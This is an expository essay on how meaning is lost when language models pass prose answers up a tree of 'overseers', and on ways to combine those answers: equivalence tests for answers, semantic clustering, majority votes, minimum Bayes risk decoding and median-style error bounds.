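Philosophers came to the same distinction by asking what makes a system digital. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, gives three conditions. The system is self-contained, so nothing outside it affects which moves are legal. Its positions have no borderline cases. The legality of any move can be checked in a finite number of steps. Chess meets all three conditions, but politics and courtship fail the first because almost anything could turn out to be relevant.

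Haugeland explains the advantage of such systems with a poker game. Players could bet with chips or with tablespoons of coloured sand, where blue is worth 100, red 10 and white 1. Suppose someone bets 613 in sand, measured to within 2 percent. The error on the six blue spoonfuls is worth about 12, four times the value of all the white sand in the bet. With chips, the three white ones still matter because anyone can count the six blue ones exactly. Haugeland adds that the advantage grows with the size of the system, since small errors in one part can cause larger ones in the next, as they can in an answer tree.

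Müller (2013), in *What is a digital state?*, quotes a later definition in which Haugeland asks for a "positive" technique for producing and recognising symbols, meaning one that can succeed completely. One can recreate a chess position exactly, but a billiards position only to within some margin. By this test the alphabet is digital, as Lavagnino notes in *Digital and Analog Texts*. There is no letter halfway between A and B, and anybody can copy a sentence letter for letter. Restating the sentence in other words is more like recreating the billiards position, because some restatements are better than others and it's hard to say what complete success would be. As a result, Lavagnino notes, full-text search finds word forms easily but meanings badly.

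Nelson Goodman drew the line more exactly in *Languages of Art* (1968). He wanted to know what a notation is, and why one can copy a musical score but not a painting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) lists his five requirements. Two concern the symbols themselves:

- no mark belongs to more than one character
- it is always possible in principle to tell which character a mark belongs to.

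Epp (1993) explains in *The Analog/Digital Distinction in the Philosophy of Mind* that engineers value circuits that can read a signal of 6.38 as a 6, because the circuit can then send on a clean 6 and the small error goes no further. Von Neumann's restoring stages depend on this kind of correction.

Goodman's other three requirements concern what the symbols stand for:

- no character is ambiguous
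- no two characters apply to the same thing
- it is always possible to tell which character a thing falls under.

English meets the first two requirements for a notation but fails the others. "Cape" can mean a piece of land or a piece of clothing, and "man" and "doctor" can both describe the same person. Either problem can spoil a vote. Two overseers can write the same word and mean different things. If asked who found the leak, one can write "a farmer" and the other "a woman from the east side". These answers aren't paraphrases, but both can be true of the same person. Vague words break the last requirement, because no measurement settles whether a summer was "fairly dry".

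The symbols are therefore easy to protect well. The computers that store and send overseers' answers already use error-correcting codes, which preserve a false sentence as accurately as a true one. Haugeland describes the cases where handling the symbols correctly is enough to guarantee truth. In algebra, if the starting formulas are true and every rule leads from truths to truths, a machine that follows the rules will produce only truths, even though it doesn't use the formulas' meanings. He thought conversation needed much more. A reply has to be relevant and worth saying as well as true, and he knew of no satisfactory account of what it is to make sense.

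### From arithmetic to prose and back

The amount of content prose loses in practice is usually hard to measure, because someone has to judge whether two texts agree. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, avoided this problem by starting from arithmetic. One language model turned an expression such as (A + B) × C into a short word problem without mathematical notation. A second model read only the word problem and tried to reconstruct the original expression. A program then checked whether the two expressions were equivalent, so B + A counted as the same as A + B.

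The instruction "Take A, add B and multiply by C" could mean (A + B) × C or A + (B × C). If A is 2, B is 3 and C is 4, the first gives 20 and the second gives 14. Both readings are valid arithmetic, so a reader who picks the wrong one gets no warning.

Suau and colleagues at Apple used 2,450 expressions with two to eight operations, nested two to six levels deep. They tested every pairing of 16 models, including each model with itself. Twelve were open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four were commercial: GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Readers were shown three worked examples, while writers were shown none. The researchers always took each model's most probable output and switched off its extended reasoning.

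The best pair, with GPT-5 writing and Gemini-3.1-Pro reading, recovered 92.9 percent of the expressions. Pairs drawn from the four commercial models averaged 74.7 percent, while pairs drawn from the twelve open models averaged only 9.4 percent. Recovery also depended heavily on which model wrote and which read. When Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote and the open model Gemma-3-27B read, they recovered 64.8 percent of the expressions, compared with 4.4 percent when the roles were reversed.

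To find out where the failures arose, Suau and colleagues checked whether any of the 16 readers could recover the expression from a given word problem. If none could, they attributed the failure to the writer. At least 73.6 percent of failures were of this kind. A vote among readers can't correct these failures, because if a writer clearly describes the wrong expression, competent readers will all recover that wrong expression.

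However, weak writers account for much of the 73.6 percent. When a commercial model wrote the text, some reader recovered the right expression in 60 to 97 percent of the failed cases, so most of those failures count as reading errors. The test favors writers, because one success in 16 makes a failure count as a reading error even if the wording was ambiguous. Still, for the strongest models, the figures suggest that several readers of one text could often correct each other, provided their readings are in a form a program can compare.

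Some of the loss could have come from readers who were bad at handling expressions of any kind. To check, the researchers gave the same expressions to the open Qwen3 models in two unambiguous computer notations. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered 85 to 88 percent from the notations, and 18 to 20 percentage points less from even the best writer's prose. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters did about equally badly with notation and prose, because they were not fluent in the notations either.

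The loss also depended on the shape of the expression. Expressions that can be read from left to right, such as ((A + B) × C) − D, survived better than expressions of the same size that keep opening new brackets to the right, such as A − (B × (C + D)). When commercial models did the writing, success fell from 88 percent for three operations to 71 percent for eight. Reasoning in an answer tree is often nested in the same way, with conditions inside exceptions inside recommendations.

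Training considerably reduced the loss of meaning. Suau and colleagues trained ten of the open models on about 3,600 examples with the same four operations and tree shapes as the test, but different letters and numbers. Before training, readers recovered between 0.1 and 26.9 percent of the expressions from these models' prose, depending on the writer. After training, readers recovered 52 to 60 percent, compared with 45 percent from the prose of Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had no such training. The readers in this comparison were the untrained models, so the improvement came from clearer prose.

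Suau and colleagues call this an upper limit because the training was so close to the test. When they trained the models on invented operations with coloured objects instead, nine of the ten improved by 3 to 17 points, and none matched Gemini-3.1-Pro. Models that reason before they write might also lose less. But arithmetic is a favourable case, since every expression has an exact meaning and a program can decide whether two are equal. The researchers note that their method does not carry over to tasks such as planning, where many answers can be right and have no standard form.

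Even a 7 percent loss compounds when it repeats at every level of a tree. If each level passed its result upwards with the best pair's success rate, and failures were independent, the result would survive five levels 69 percent of the time and ten levels 48 percent of the time. This estimate is pessimistic for a tree run by strong models, because most answers are simpler than an expression with eight operations.

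### Retelling

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote a 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it. They gave it to Gemini 3.0 Flash with the instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then gave the output to a fresh copy of the model, and so on for 100 steps. Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 of the 26 pieces survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the text changed little.

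Names, places and the main sum of money tended to survive retelling, while quotations, attributions and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. In the drought example, one overseer gave each resident's daily use as "about 150, more in summer". "More in summer" is the kind of detail that gets lost in retelling, and it could determine the answer in a summer drought.

Some of the loss was deliberate, since the instruction asked only for the important parts. A chain of plain copies would have kept all 26. But overseers in an answer tree also have to select, because they can't pass on everything they have read.

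The retellings moved towards the model's own tendencies, so their levelling off only slightly resembles the effect of von Neumann's restoring stages, which move a bundle of wires back towards the right value. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with texts that expressed very different degrees of certainty, and all of them drifted towards moderate confidence. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) had already found that biases too small to notice in one output can grow over repeated retellings and draw texts towards common end states. The strength of this pull varied by property and was greater for toxicity than for length.

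Using a variety of models does not reliably prevent this. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) sent texts through chains of translations and found that adding more languages or models often increased the distortion. Variety helps a vote when it makes errors independent, but a chain has no vote, and each added language or model is another chance to change the content.

People have the same trouble. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite many earlier studies in which human retellings became simpler and more alike, and lost their expressions of doubt. In their experiment, volunteers read either an original text or one that had gone through 100 retellings. Those who read the retold version remembered the facts less well but rated the text as more polished and more credible. An overseer who judges a subanswer by how well it reads could therefore come to trust it more as it loses content.

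## Deciding when two answers say the same thing

Redundant computation normally relies on each problem having one correct answer. If three circuits add the same numbers, all working circuits produce the same bits, so a mismatch reveals a fault. But three overseers who answer in prose can all do good work and still write different texts. A vote among them therefore requires an equivalence test, a procedure that decides whether two answers mean the same thing.

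Without a test for whether two answers say the same thing, adding overseers may not reduce errors at all. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each overseer picks one of the hundred at random, so each is wrong 1 percent of the time. If nobody can tell that the good answers have anything in common, any rule for combining the overseers' answers has to treat all hundred alike. Since the overseers are equally likely to pick each answer, the rule is equally likely to produce each one, and its result is bad 1 percent of the time, however many overseers take part. If a test could recognise the 99 good answers as saying the same thing, a vote among three overseers would go wrong only when at least two picked the bad answer, about 0.03 percent of the time.

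Voting on exact wording can also do harm. Suppose 10 percent of overseers give the same bad answer, and the other 90 percent are spread evenly over 20 wordings of a good one. Each good wording gets about 4.5 percent of a large vote, so the bad answer wins. In a vote among three overseers, all three texts differ 85 percent of the time. When at least two match, they match on the bad answer 19 percent of the time, nearly twice the error rate of a single overseer.

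If a share b of overseers give the bad answer and the rest are spread evenly over m good wordings, the bad answer wins a large vote whenever m is greater than (1 − b)/b, which is 9 in this example. If a program could count the 20 good wordings as one answer, that answer would get 90 percent of the votes and the bad one 10 percent, and nine overseers voting would pick the bad answer less than once in a thousand votes.

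### Grouping answers by meaning

The usual remedy is to group answers that say the same thing and count the votes for each group. A program can start by removing differences that almost never matter. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, change all letters to lower case and delete punctuation and articles, so that "The reservoir." matches "reservoir". This is fast and gives the same result every time, but it can't match "150 litres" with "0.15 cubic metres" unless someone writes a rule for units. It can also create false matches, because deleting every full stop turns 1.50 into 150.

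The next step is to compare meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used entailment for this. One statement entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is. "The town has two working wells" entails "The town has a working well", but not the other way round, so these answers differ. Two answers count as the same only if each entails the other. The procedure works as follows:

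1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing group. A small language model, trained for this task, labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, once in each direction. It sees the question along with each answer, because "Paris" is not a statement on its own.
3. If both labels are entailment, add the answer to that group. If no group matches, start a new one.
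4. Repeat until no answers are left.

Ten answers require at most 45 comparisons, and fewer if many of them agree.

Kuhn and colleagues wanted to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answer. They calculated the semantic entropy, which is

−Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the total probability of all the answers in group c. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three texts count as different, and 0.33 if the two that name Paris share a group. A vote can use the same groups, and Paris then leads London by nine to one.

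Kuhn and colleagues took ten answers per question from OPT, a language model with 30 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Sorted by meaning, the answers fell into 1.9 groups on average when the model's main answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. This is some evidence that wrong answers to trivia questions tend to differ from each other, which helps a vote, though a model can also repeat one wrong answer consistently.

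More recent work often uses a general-purpose language model as the judge. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026), the judge receives the question, one answer and a list of short labels for the groups found so far. It chooses a label or writes a new one, and is instructed not to work out the answer itself. This takes one call per answer, whereas the entailment method may need a comparison for every pair. Manchingal and colleagues take a more cautious approach, asking five differently trained versions of a model whether two answers are the same and grouping the answers only if all five agree that they are.

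### Near matches do not form groups

Sorting answers into groups makes sense only if sameness is an equivalence relation, which means that it has three properties:

- reflexive: every answer says the same as itself
- symmetric: if A says the same as B, then B says the same as A
- transitive: if A says the same as B, and B says the same as C, then A says the same as C.

An equivalence relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it puts every answer in exactly one group. Strict logical entailment in both directions has all three properties. A test that tolerates small differences usually isn't transitive, because several small differences can add up to a large one.

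Under the procedure above, the order in which a program takes the answers can change the winner. Suppose seven overseers estimate how many litres of water each resident of a town uses in a day. They answer 140, 150, 160, 160, 250, 250 and 250, and the test treats two figures as the same if they differ by no more than 10. If the program starts with 150, then 140 and both 160s join it, and this group beats the 250s by four votes to three. If the program takes the answers in ascending order, it starts with 140, and 150 joins it. The 160s are too far from 140, so they form their own group. The groups then have two, two and three members, and 250 wins.

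Even after comparing every pair of answers, a program may have no consistent way to group them. If 150 matches both 140 and 160, but those two don't match each other, any grouping contradicts at least one of the three judgements. The program could merge all answers connected by a chain of matches, but with enough answers in between, 140 and 250 would end up in the same group. Rounding every figure to the nearest ten would make matching transitive, but it would separate 154 from 156.

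Verbal answers can form chains too. "The reservoir will last" is close to "will almost certainly last", which is close to "will probably last", and a few more steps lead to "might last", which means something different from "will last". Accepting any two answers that don't contradict each other is a looser test, but it has the same weakness. If the question is who found the leak, "a farmer" is compatible with both "a man" and "a woman", which are incompatible with each other.

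Kuhn and colleagues concede that their test is not strictly transitive and that the groups may depend on the order of comparison. They say this caused no noticeable problem because the matches usually looked clear-cut when they inspected them. That is plausible for trivia answers a few words long, but estimates, probabilities and recommendations leave much more room for chains in which each answer matches the next but the first doesn't match the last. Manchingal and colleagues take answers in order of probability, which makes the groups repeatable but doesn't make the test transitive.

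### What the answer is for

Whether 140 and 160 litres are the same answer depends on what the figure is for. This suggests a different definition, under which two answers are the same if the overseer at the parent node would act the same way on either. This definition gives an equivalence relation if the overseer always gives the same reply to the same information and the replies can be compared exactly. If A and B lead to the same reply, and B and C do too, then so do A and C.

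In the drought example, the reservoir holds 700,000 cubic metres, enough for 40,000 people for 90 days if each uses no more than 194 litres a day. Figures of 140, 150 and 160 litres all mean the town can get through the drought, and 250 means it can't. Grouping the answers by consequence therefore gives four votes for "yes" and three for "no", whatever order the answers come in.

But the overseer directly above multiplies the figure by the number of residents and reports the town's daily use as 5,600, 6,000 or 6,400 cubic metres, rather than answering yes or no. The answers therefore still disagree at that level. The disagreement disappears at the root, so a program that used this definition would have to carry every candidate answer up the whole tree before it could count the votes. If the replies along the way were paragraphs, the program would also need an equivalence test for those.

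How answers should be grouped also depends on the other subanswers. If the reservoir held only 550,000 cubic metres, the limit would be 153 litres per person. Answers in the 160s would then belong with those in the 250s, and "no" would win by five votes to two. An error in the reservoir's volume could therefore change how the program groups answers to a different question.

Finally, a parent may act the same way on a right answer and a wrong one. An estimate of 20 litres a day is far too low for this town but leads to the same conclusion as 150. Treating the two as the same does not affect this decision, but it could do harm if another part of the tree used the figure to size a water pipe. A compromise that needs less computation would be to tell the judge what the parent will use the answer for and let it decide which differences matter. The judge would then need to understand the parent's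 task as well as the two answers.

### How well the groups match a person's

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of grouping answers with a person's judgement. With the help of a language model, the researchers wrote 131 short-answer questions, each with more than one correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 100 times, and a human annotator grouped the answers. The researchers then measured pairwise agreement, the share of answer pairs on which a method and the annotator agreed about whether the two answers were the same.

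The table lists these results alongside earlier ones from Kuhn and colleagues, who labelled 300 samples by hand for each of two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. Each CoQA question is about a short passage.

| Source | Answers | Method | Measure | Result (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | TriviaQA | Two-way entailment, small model | Accuracy | 92.7 |
| Kuhn and colleagues | CoQA | Two-way entailment, small model | Accuracy | about 95 |
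| McCabe and colleagues | Several meanings per question | Two-way entailment, small model | Pairwise agreement | 85 |
| McCabe and colleagues | Several meanings per question | Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | Pairwise agreement | 84 |
| McCabe and colleagues | One meaning per question | Two-way entailment, small model | Pairwise agreement | 89 |
| McCabe and colleagues | One meaning per question | Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | Pairwise agreement | 80 |

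The last two rows cover questions for which the annotator put all 100 answers in one group, so every disagreement is a pair that the method wrongly separated. GPT-4o-mini separated one pair in five. If the stray answers mostly end up alone, the main group still holds about 89 percent of the answers and easily wins a vote. McCabe and colleagues also tried clustering by embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and by most measures this did no better than entailment.

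Matta and colleagues give a more recent and higher figure of about 94 percent for the accuracy of language models as grouping judges on short factual questions, citing *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026). Most of the errors came from long-winded refusals to answer, which the judge had put in separate groups, so it was more accurate on substantive answers. A typical question from Lamb and colleagues asks whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play. A judge should group "Shylock" with "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" and put "Jessica" in a separate group.

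A test of whether two answers say the same thing is less accurate when the answers are poorly formed. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the randomness of the answering model until it often produced nonsense, the accuracy of their test fell to 61 percent.

All these figures come from short answers. Long answers are harder to group, even for a perfect judge, because they rarely say exactly the same thing. Suppose a question has ten points worth making, and each overseer includes each point with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Two overseers make the same selection with probability (0.8² + 0.2²)^10, or about 2 percent. A strict test would correctly put almost every answer in its own group, leaving almost no matching answers for a vote to count. A looser test requires a judgment about which omissions matter, which brings back the problem with transitivity. Kuhn and colleagues expected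 that extending their method to summaries would require better ways of recognising paraphrases.

Mistakes in grouping matter because the equivalence test is part of the decoder. In a majority vote over a bundle of wires, every wire in the majority carries the same bit, so any of them can represent it. But a group of texts may include a wrong answer that the test misclassified as equivalent, and a program that has to pass one text upwards may select that one.

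Suppose three overseers each err with probability ε, and the program passes on a random text from the winning group. About 3ε of the time, one of the three answers is wrong. If the test then puts all three in one group with probability δ, the wrong text goes up a third of the time. The node's chance of failure is now about

3ε² + εδ.

If the test is perfect, the earlier tree of 10,000 nodes with ε = 0.001 still fails about 3 percent of the time. It fails 12 percent of the time if δ is 1 percent, and 41 percent if δ is 5 percent.

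Treating two equivalent answers as different is usually less serious than treating two different answers as the same. If no group has a majority, the program can ask more overseers, which takes time but doesn't pass on an error. The mistake becomes dangerous when several overseers give the same wrong answer in similar words, because the right answers can then be split among smaller groups and lose the vote.

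### Matching against a known answer

Comparing answers is much easier when a correct one is available. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied answer matching as a way to grade language models. A grading model sees a question, a free-text answer and a correct reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match.

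One test of the method used the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check by fixed rules. Scott's π measured how well each grader agreed with the program, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without one. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer.

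With a reference answer, the grader no longer has to solve the problem. The reference also removes the difficulty with transitivity, because the grader checks once whether each answer matches the reference, and the order of the checks makes no difference.

Mathematical answers are unusually easy to compare, so Chandak and colleagues also had people grade answers from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two collections of difficult exam questions in many subjects. Recent models that were given a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The researchers note that matching would have looked much less convincing with models from two years earlier.

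An answer tree has no reference answers, since an overseer who already had the correct answer would not need to ask. The benchmark result still partly applies, because two texts can match without either being right. A good matcher could therefore compare two overseers' answers. But each benchmark question was specific enough to have only one correct answer, apart from paraphrases, and many of an overseer's questions are not. If a program uses one overseer's answer as the reference, the choice of overseer can also change which answers are grouped together, as it did with the seven estimates.

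Chandak and colleagues give an example where a reference answer doesn't help. The task is to draw a network of points and lines that contains a loop. Checking a network for loops is easy, but deciding whether two large networks are the same apart from their labels can be much harder. A network that differs from the reference may also be just as correct.

### Several good answers to one question

Many ordinary questions, like the one about networks, have several correct answers. One question in McCabe and colleagues' collection asks for a piece of classical music by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred. Ten people could give ten different correct answers, and a perfect equivalence test would correctly show that no two are equivalent. The same is true of "What should the town do about its water supply?" if rationing, a new well and a pipeline would all work. Grouping by meaning can't fix this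 version of the case of 99 good answers.

A program can at least detect that a vote is unlikely to settle such a question. McCabe and colleagues use the Good-Turing estimate, which Irving Good published in 1953. If f of n answers match no other answer, the chance that the next answer will match one already seen is about 1 − f/n. With ten answers drawn at random from a hundred equally likely ones, about nine will match no other, so the estimate is about 10 percent. A low estimate doesn't show whether there are many good answers, many bad ones or an equivalence test that is too strict.

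Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, argue that when a question has several adequate answers, a model should be judged on whether each of its answers is adequate, not on whether they agree. Their example is "What is a date?", which could refer to a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. A model that gives all three answers has made no mistake, but its semantic entropy is higher than that of a model that keeps repeating the same nonsense.

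Ilia and Aziz proposed measuring the share of a model's answers that a judge considers adequate, and tested how well this predicted whether the model's main answer was correct. For 50 ambiguous questions about short passages, they grouped the answers by hand, giving semantic entropy the best possible groups. The share of adequate answers still predicted correctness better, even when a language model judged adequacy. More accurate grouping could not have closed that gap, because the problem was measuring agreement instead of adequacy. The test covered only short answers, and Ilia and Aziz point out that each new kind of task needs its own judge of adequacy.

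With 99 good answers and one bad one, even an unreliable judge of adequacy can get below the 1 percent limit. If it accepts 90 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones, bad answers fall from 1 percent of the total to about 0.2 percent of those it accepts. A second judge could reduce this further if the two don't make the same mistakes. But a judge of adequacy has to assess whether an answer is good, usually without a reference, and this is the task on which DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.98 to 0.72.

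## Using similarity scores in place of distance between codewords

A test that sorts answers into "same" and "different" needs a cutoff, and chains of near matches make the choice of cutoff arbitrary. A decoder for an error-correcting code instead measures how far the received string is from the codewords and picks the nearest one. If there were a good measure of the distance between meanings, a program might combine prose answers in a similar way, without grouping them.

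### From texts to points

Similarity scores usually come from an embedding model, a neural network that turns any text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list is the same length for every text, often several hundred numbers. Developers train the model on texts that belong together and texts that don't, until the texts that belong together have vectors pointing in similar directions.

If every text's vector is scaled to length 1, the texts become points on a sphere. The cosine similarity of two texts is then the sum of the products of their vectors' corresponding coordinates, so (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. This sum equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so a similarity of 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

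### The most central answer

With a distance d, a program can choose the answer that is closest on average to all the others. For N answers y₁ to y_N, it picks the yᵢ with the smallest value of

(1/N) · Σⱼ d(yᵢ, yⱼ).

This is minimum Bayes risk decoding, where "risk" means the expected distance from an answer drawn at random. Kumar and Byrne used it to choose among possible translations in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004). Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann show in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) that majority voting is a special case. If d is 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others, an answer's average distance is the share of answers that differ from it, which is smallest for the most common answer. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues found in *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) that several later methods were also special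 cases, although their inventors had not mentioned the older idea.

The order of comparison no longer affects the result. For the seven estimates of daily water use (140, 150, 160, 160, 250, 250 and 250 litres), the program always picks 160 because it has the smallest total distance to the others, at 300, compared with 330 for 150, 380 for 140 and 390 for 250.

Similarity scores can also let a good answer win when differences in wording would split its vote. Suppose again that 10 percent of overseers give the same bad answer and the rest are spread evenly over 20 wordings of a good one. If any two good wordings are 0.2 apart and the bad answer is 0.8 from all of them, a good wording's average distance from all the overseers' answers is about 0.25, and the bad answer's is 0.72. Choosing the answer with the smallest average distance therefore selects a good wording, whereas exact matching would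 choose the bad answer.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding picks the answer that is most similar, on average, to the other answers it receives, and that answer may not be near the truth. Ideally the average would be taken over what people would write, but nobody knows that distribution. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) makes explicit that the model's own answers are used instead. If most of them share a mistake, the chosen answer will probably share it too.

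The answer most similar to the others can also be a bad choice when there are several kinds of good answer. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt tells a model to write either a list of steps to fix the router or an email asking for a replacement, but not both. Of six replies, two are lists, three are emails and one mixes the two. The standard method selects the mixture because it shares something with every other reply.

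To see how common this is, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of replies containing different types, such as questions and statements, or lists and paragraphs. The chosen reply was also the most central one of its own type 36 percent of the time with one popular similarity score and 48 percent with another. Their modified scores, which give more weight to replies of the same type, did considerably better. In the town water example, the standard method might choose a reply proposing half a pipeline and some rationing over a reply proposing either complete plan.

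A program could also average the vectors. Tomov and colleagues prove that the point on the sphere with the smallest average cosine distance to the vectors is their mean, scaled to length 1. But that point usually isn't the vector of any existing text, and there is no simple way to convert it into text. In their translation experiments, the mean was closer to the reference translation's vector than the vectors of the answers other methods chose. When they used the translation nearest to the mean, a standard quality score barely changed.

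### Embedding-Based Agreement

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, tested a method that looks for a crowd before it looks for a centre. Embedding-Based Agreement works as follows:

1. Ask a language model the same question many times, with some randomness.
2. Turn each answer into a vector with an embedding model.
3. Merge the nearest answers into clusters, step by step, and stop at the number of clusters that best separates them.
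4. Take the largest cluster and return the answer nearest its centre.

Ontalvilla and colleagues tried this on programming problems, competition mathematics and summaries of news articles, with up to 256 answers per question. They report gains over a randomly chosen answer of up to 4 percentage points on code and 17 on mathematics. On summaries the gain was about 1 point of Rouge-1, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, though most models gained between 0.4 and 0.8 points and one of the larger ones, Qwen3-32B, gained nothing.

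Math problems are useful for comparison because a program can also extract the final answers and count exact matches. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 256 solutions per problem for the Llama models and 128 for the Qwen models.

| Model | Random solution | Embeddings of whole solutions | Embeddings of final answers | Vote on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 52.8 | 63.9 | 69.2 | 71.9 |
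| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 78.8 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen 8B | 84.5 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 86.6 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 93.2 |

The largest gains from embeddings in these results are for Llama 8B, at about 11 points with whole solutions and 16 with final answers. Whole solutions probably do worse because their embeddings also reflect differences in method and wording that don't affect the result. An ordinary vote did best for all four models. With only four solutions per problem, however, embeddings of final answers beat the vote for Llama 8B, by 60.1 percent to 58.2, perhaps because four answers often contain no clear majority.

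For Llama 8B, choosing the solution nearest the centre of all 256 worked just as well as using the clusters, but for Qwen 8B it was more than 4 points worse. The solution farthest from the centre was right only 30 percent of the time for Llama 8B, compared with 53 percent for a random one. Distance from the centre therefore helps predict whether an answer is right, at least when the wrong answers are scattered.

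### What a majority of nearby answers guarantees

Some ways of choosing a central answer have a guarantee that holds for every set of answers. The guarantee requires the distance to obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly.

Suppose more than half of the answers lie within distance r of some good answer g, which need not be among them. Then at least one answer has more than half of all the answers within 2r of it, and every answer with that property lies within 3r of g.

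The proof takes two steps:

1. Pick any answer a within r of g. Every other answer within r of g is at most r + r = 2r from a. Since these make up more than half of the total, a has the required property.
2. Let b be any answer with more than half of the answers within 2r of it. More than half also lie within r of g. Two majorities of the same set must overlap, so some answer c is within 2r of b and within r of g. Therefore b is at most 2r + r = 3r from g.

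Hsu and Sabato give this proof in *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails* (2013) and trace the technique to a 1983 textbook by Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin. The textbook's version required knowing r. Hsu and Sabato avoid this by finding, for each answer, the smallest ball around it that contains more than half of the answers. They then choose the answer with the smallest ball, whose radius is at most 2r.

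The guarantee is strong in one way, because it holds even when almost half of the answers are arbitrarily bad, or even deliberately misleading. If each answer independently has at least a two-thirds chance of being within r of g, the probability that k answers fail to give a result within 3r is at most e^(−k/18). For 100 answers this bound is about 0.4 percent, and the true probability is usually much lower.

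The factor of 3 can occur. Say the town uses 160 litres per person, and ten overseers answer 150 four times, 170 twice and 190 four times. Six of them are within 10 litres of the truth. The smallest ball around each answer that contains a majority has radius 20, so all ten tie, and the rule may return 190, which is off by 30, or three times 10. Hsu and Sabato prove that no rule that must return one of the given answers can guarantee a factor below 3 for every kind of distance.

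Minimum Bayes risk decoding has a weaker guarantee, because a large minority of faraway answers can skew the average distance but can't shrink the ball that holds a majority. If a share 1/2 + α of the answers lies within r of g, the answer with the lowest average distance is within (2 + 1/(2α))r of g. This bound is 3.25r when 90 percent of the answers are within r, 7r when 60 percent are, and 52r when 51 percent are.

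Cosine distance doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Three vectors at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees have cosine distances of 0.5 between neighbours and 1.5 between the outer two, which is more than 0.5 + 0.5. The angles between vectors do obey the inequality, and a smaller angle always means a smaller cosine distance. The smallest-ball rule therefore picks the same answer with either measure, and the guarantee holds if r is an angle.

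### How the error grows up a tree

A code's decoder removes the error completely if few enough symbols are wrong. If a majority of the answers are within some distance of a good answer, the smallest-ball rule guarantees only that its result is within three times that distance. The next overseer therefore has to work from an answer that may still contain error.

Suppose the subanswers that reach a node are off by at most e. Most overseers there add an error of at most r of their own and pass on a fraction λ of the error in what they read. Their answers are then within r + λe of a good one, and the chosen answer has an error of

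e′ ≤ 3(r + λe).

Each level multiplies the inherited error by up to 3λ. If λ is below 1/3, the bound never exceeds 3r/(1 − 3λ) at any depth. Otherwise, it grows without limit as the tree gets deeper. The table gives the bound as a multiple of r, starting from overseers at the bottom of the tree who read no subanswers.

| Fraction passed on (λ) | After 1 level | After 5 levels | After 10 levels | Limit |
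|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 12.3 | 19.5 | 30 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 15 | 30 | none |
| 0.5 | 3 | 39.6 | 340 | none |
| 1 | 3 | 363 | 88,572 | none |

This is an upper bound, reached only if the answers at every level fall in the worst possible pattern and all the errors point the same way. Independent errors usually cancel in part, and the central answer is often better than a typical one, as it was in the experiments with mathematics. The bound shows only that the guarantee isn't enough by itself to ensure that a deep tree stays accurate.

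Answers with more structure allow a better bound. If the answers are single numbers and more than half lie within r of the truth, the median does too, so the factor is 1 instead of 3. The bound then becomes r + λe, which stays finite whenever λ is below 1. In the example with ten overseers, the median is 170, which is off by 10. No rule as simple as taking the median exists for paragraphs.

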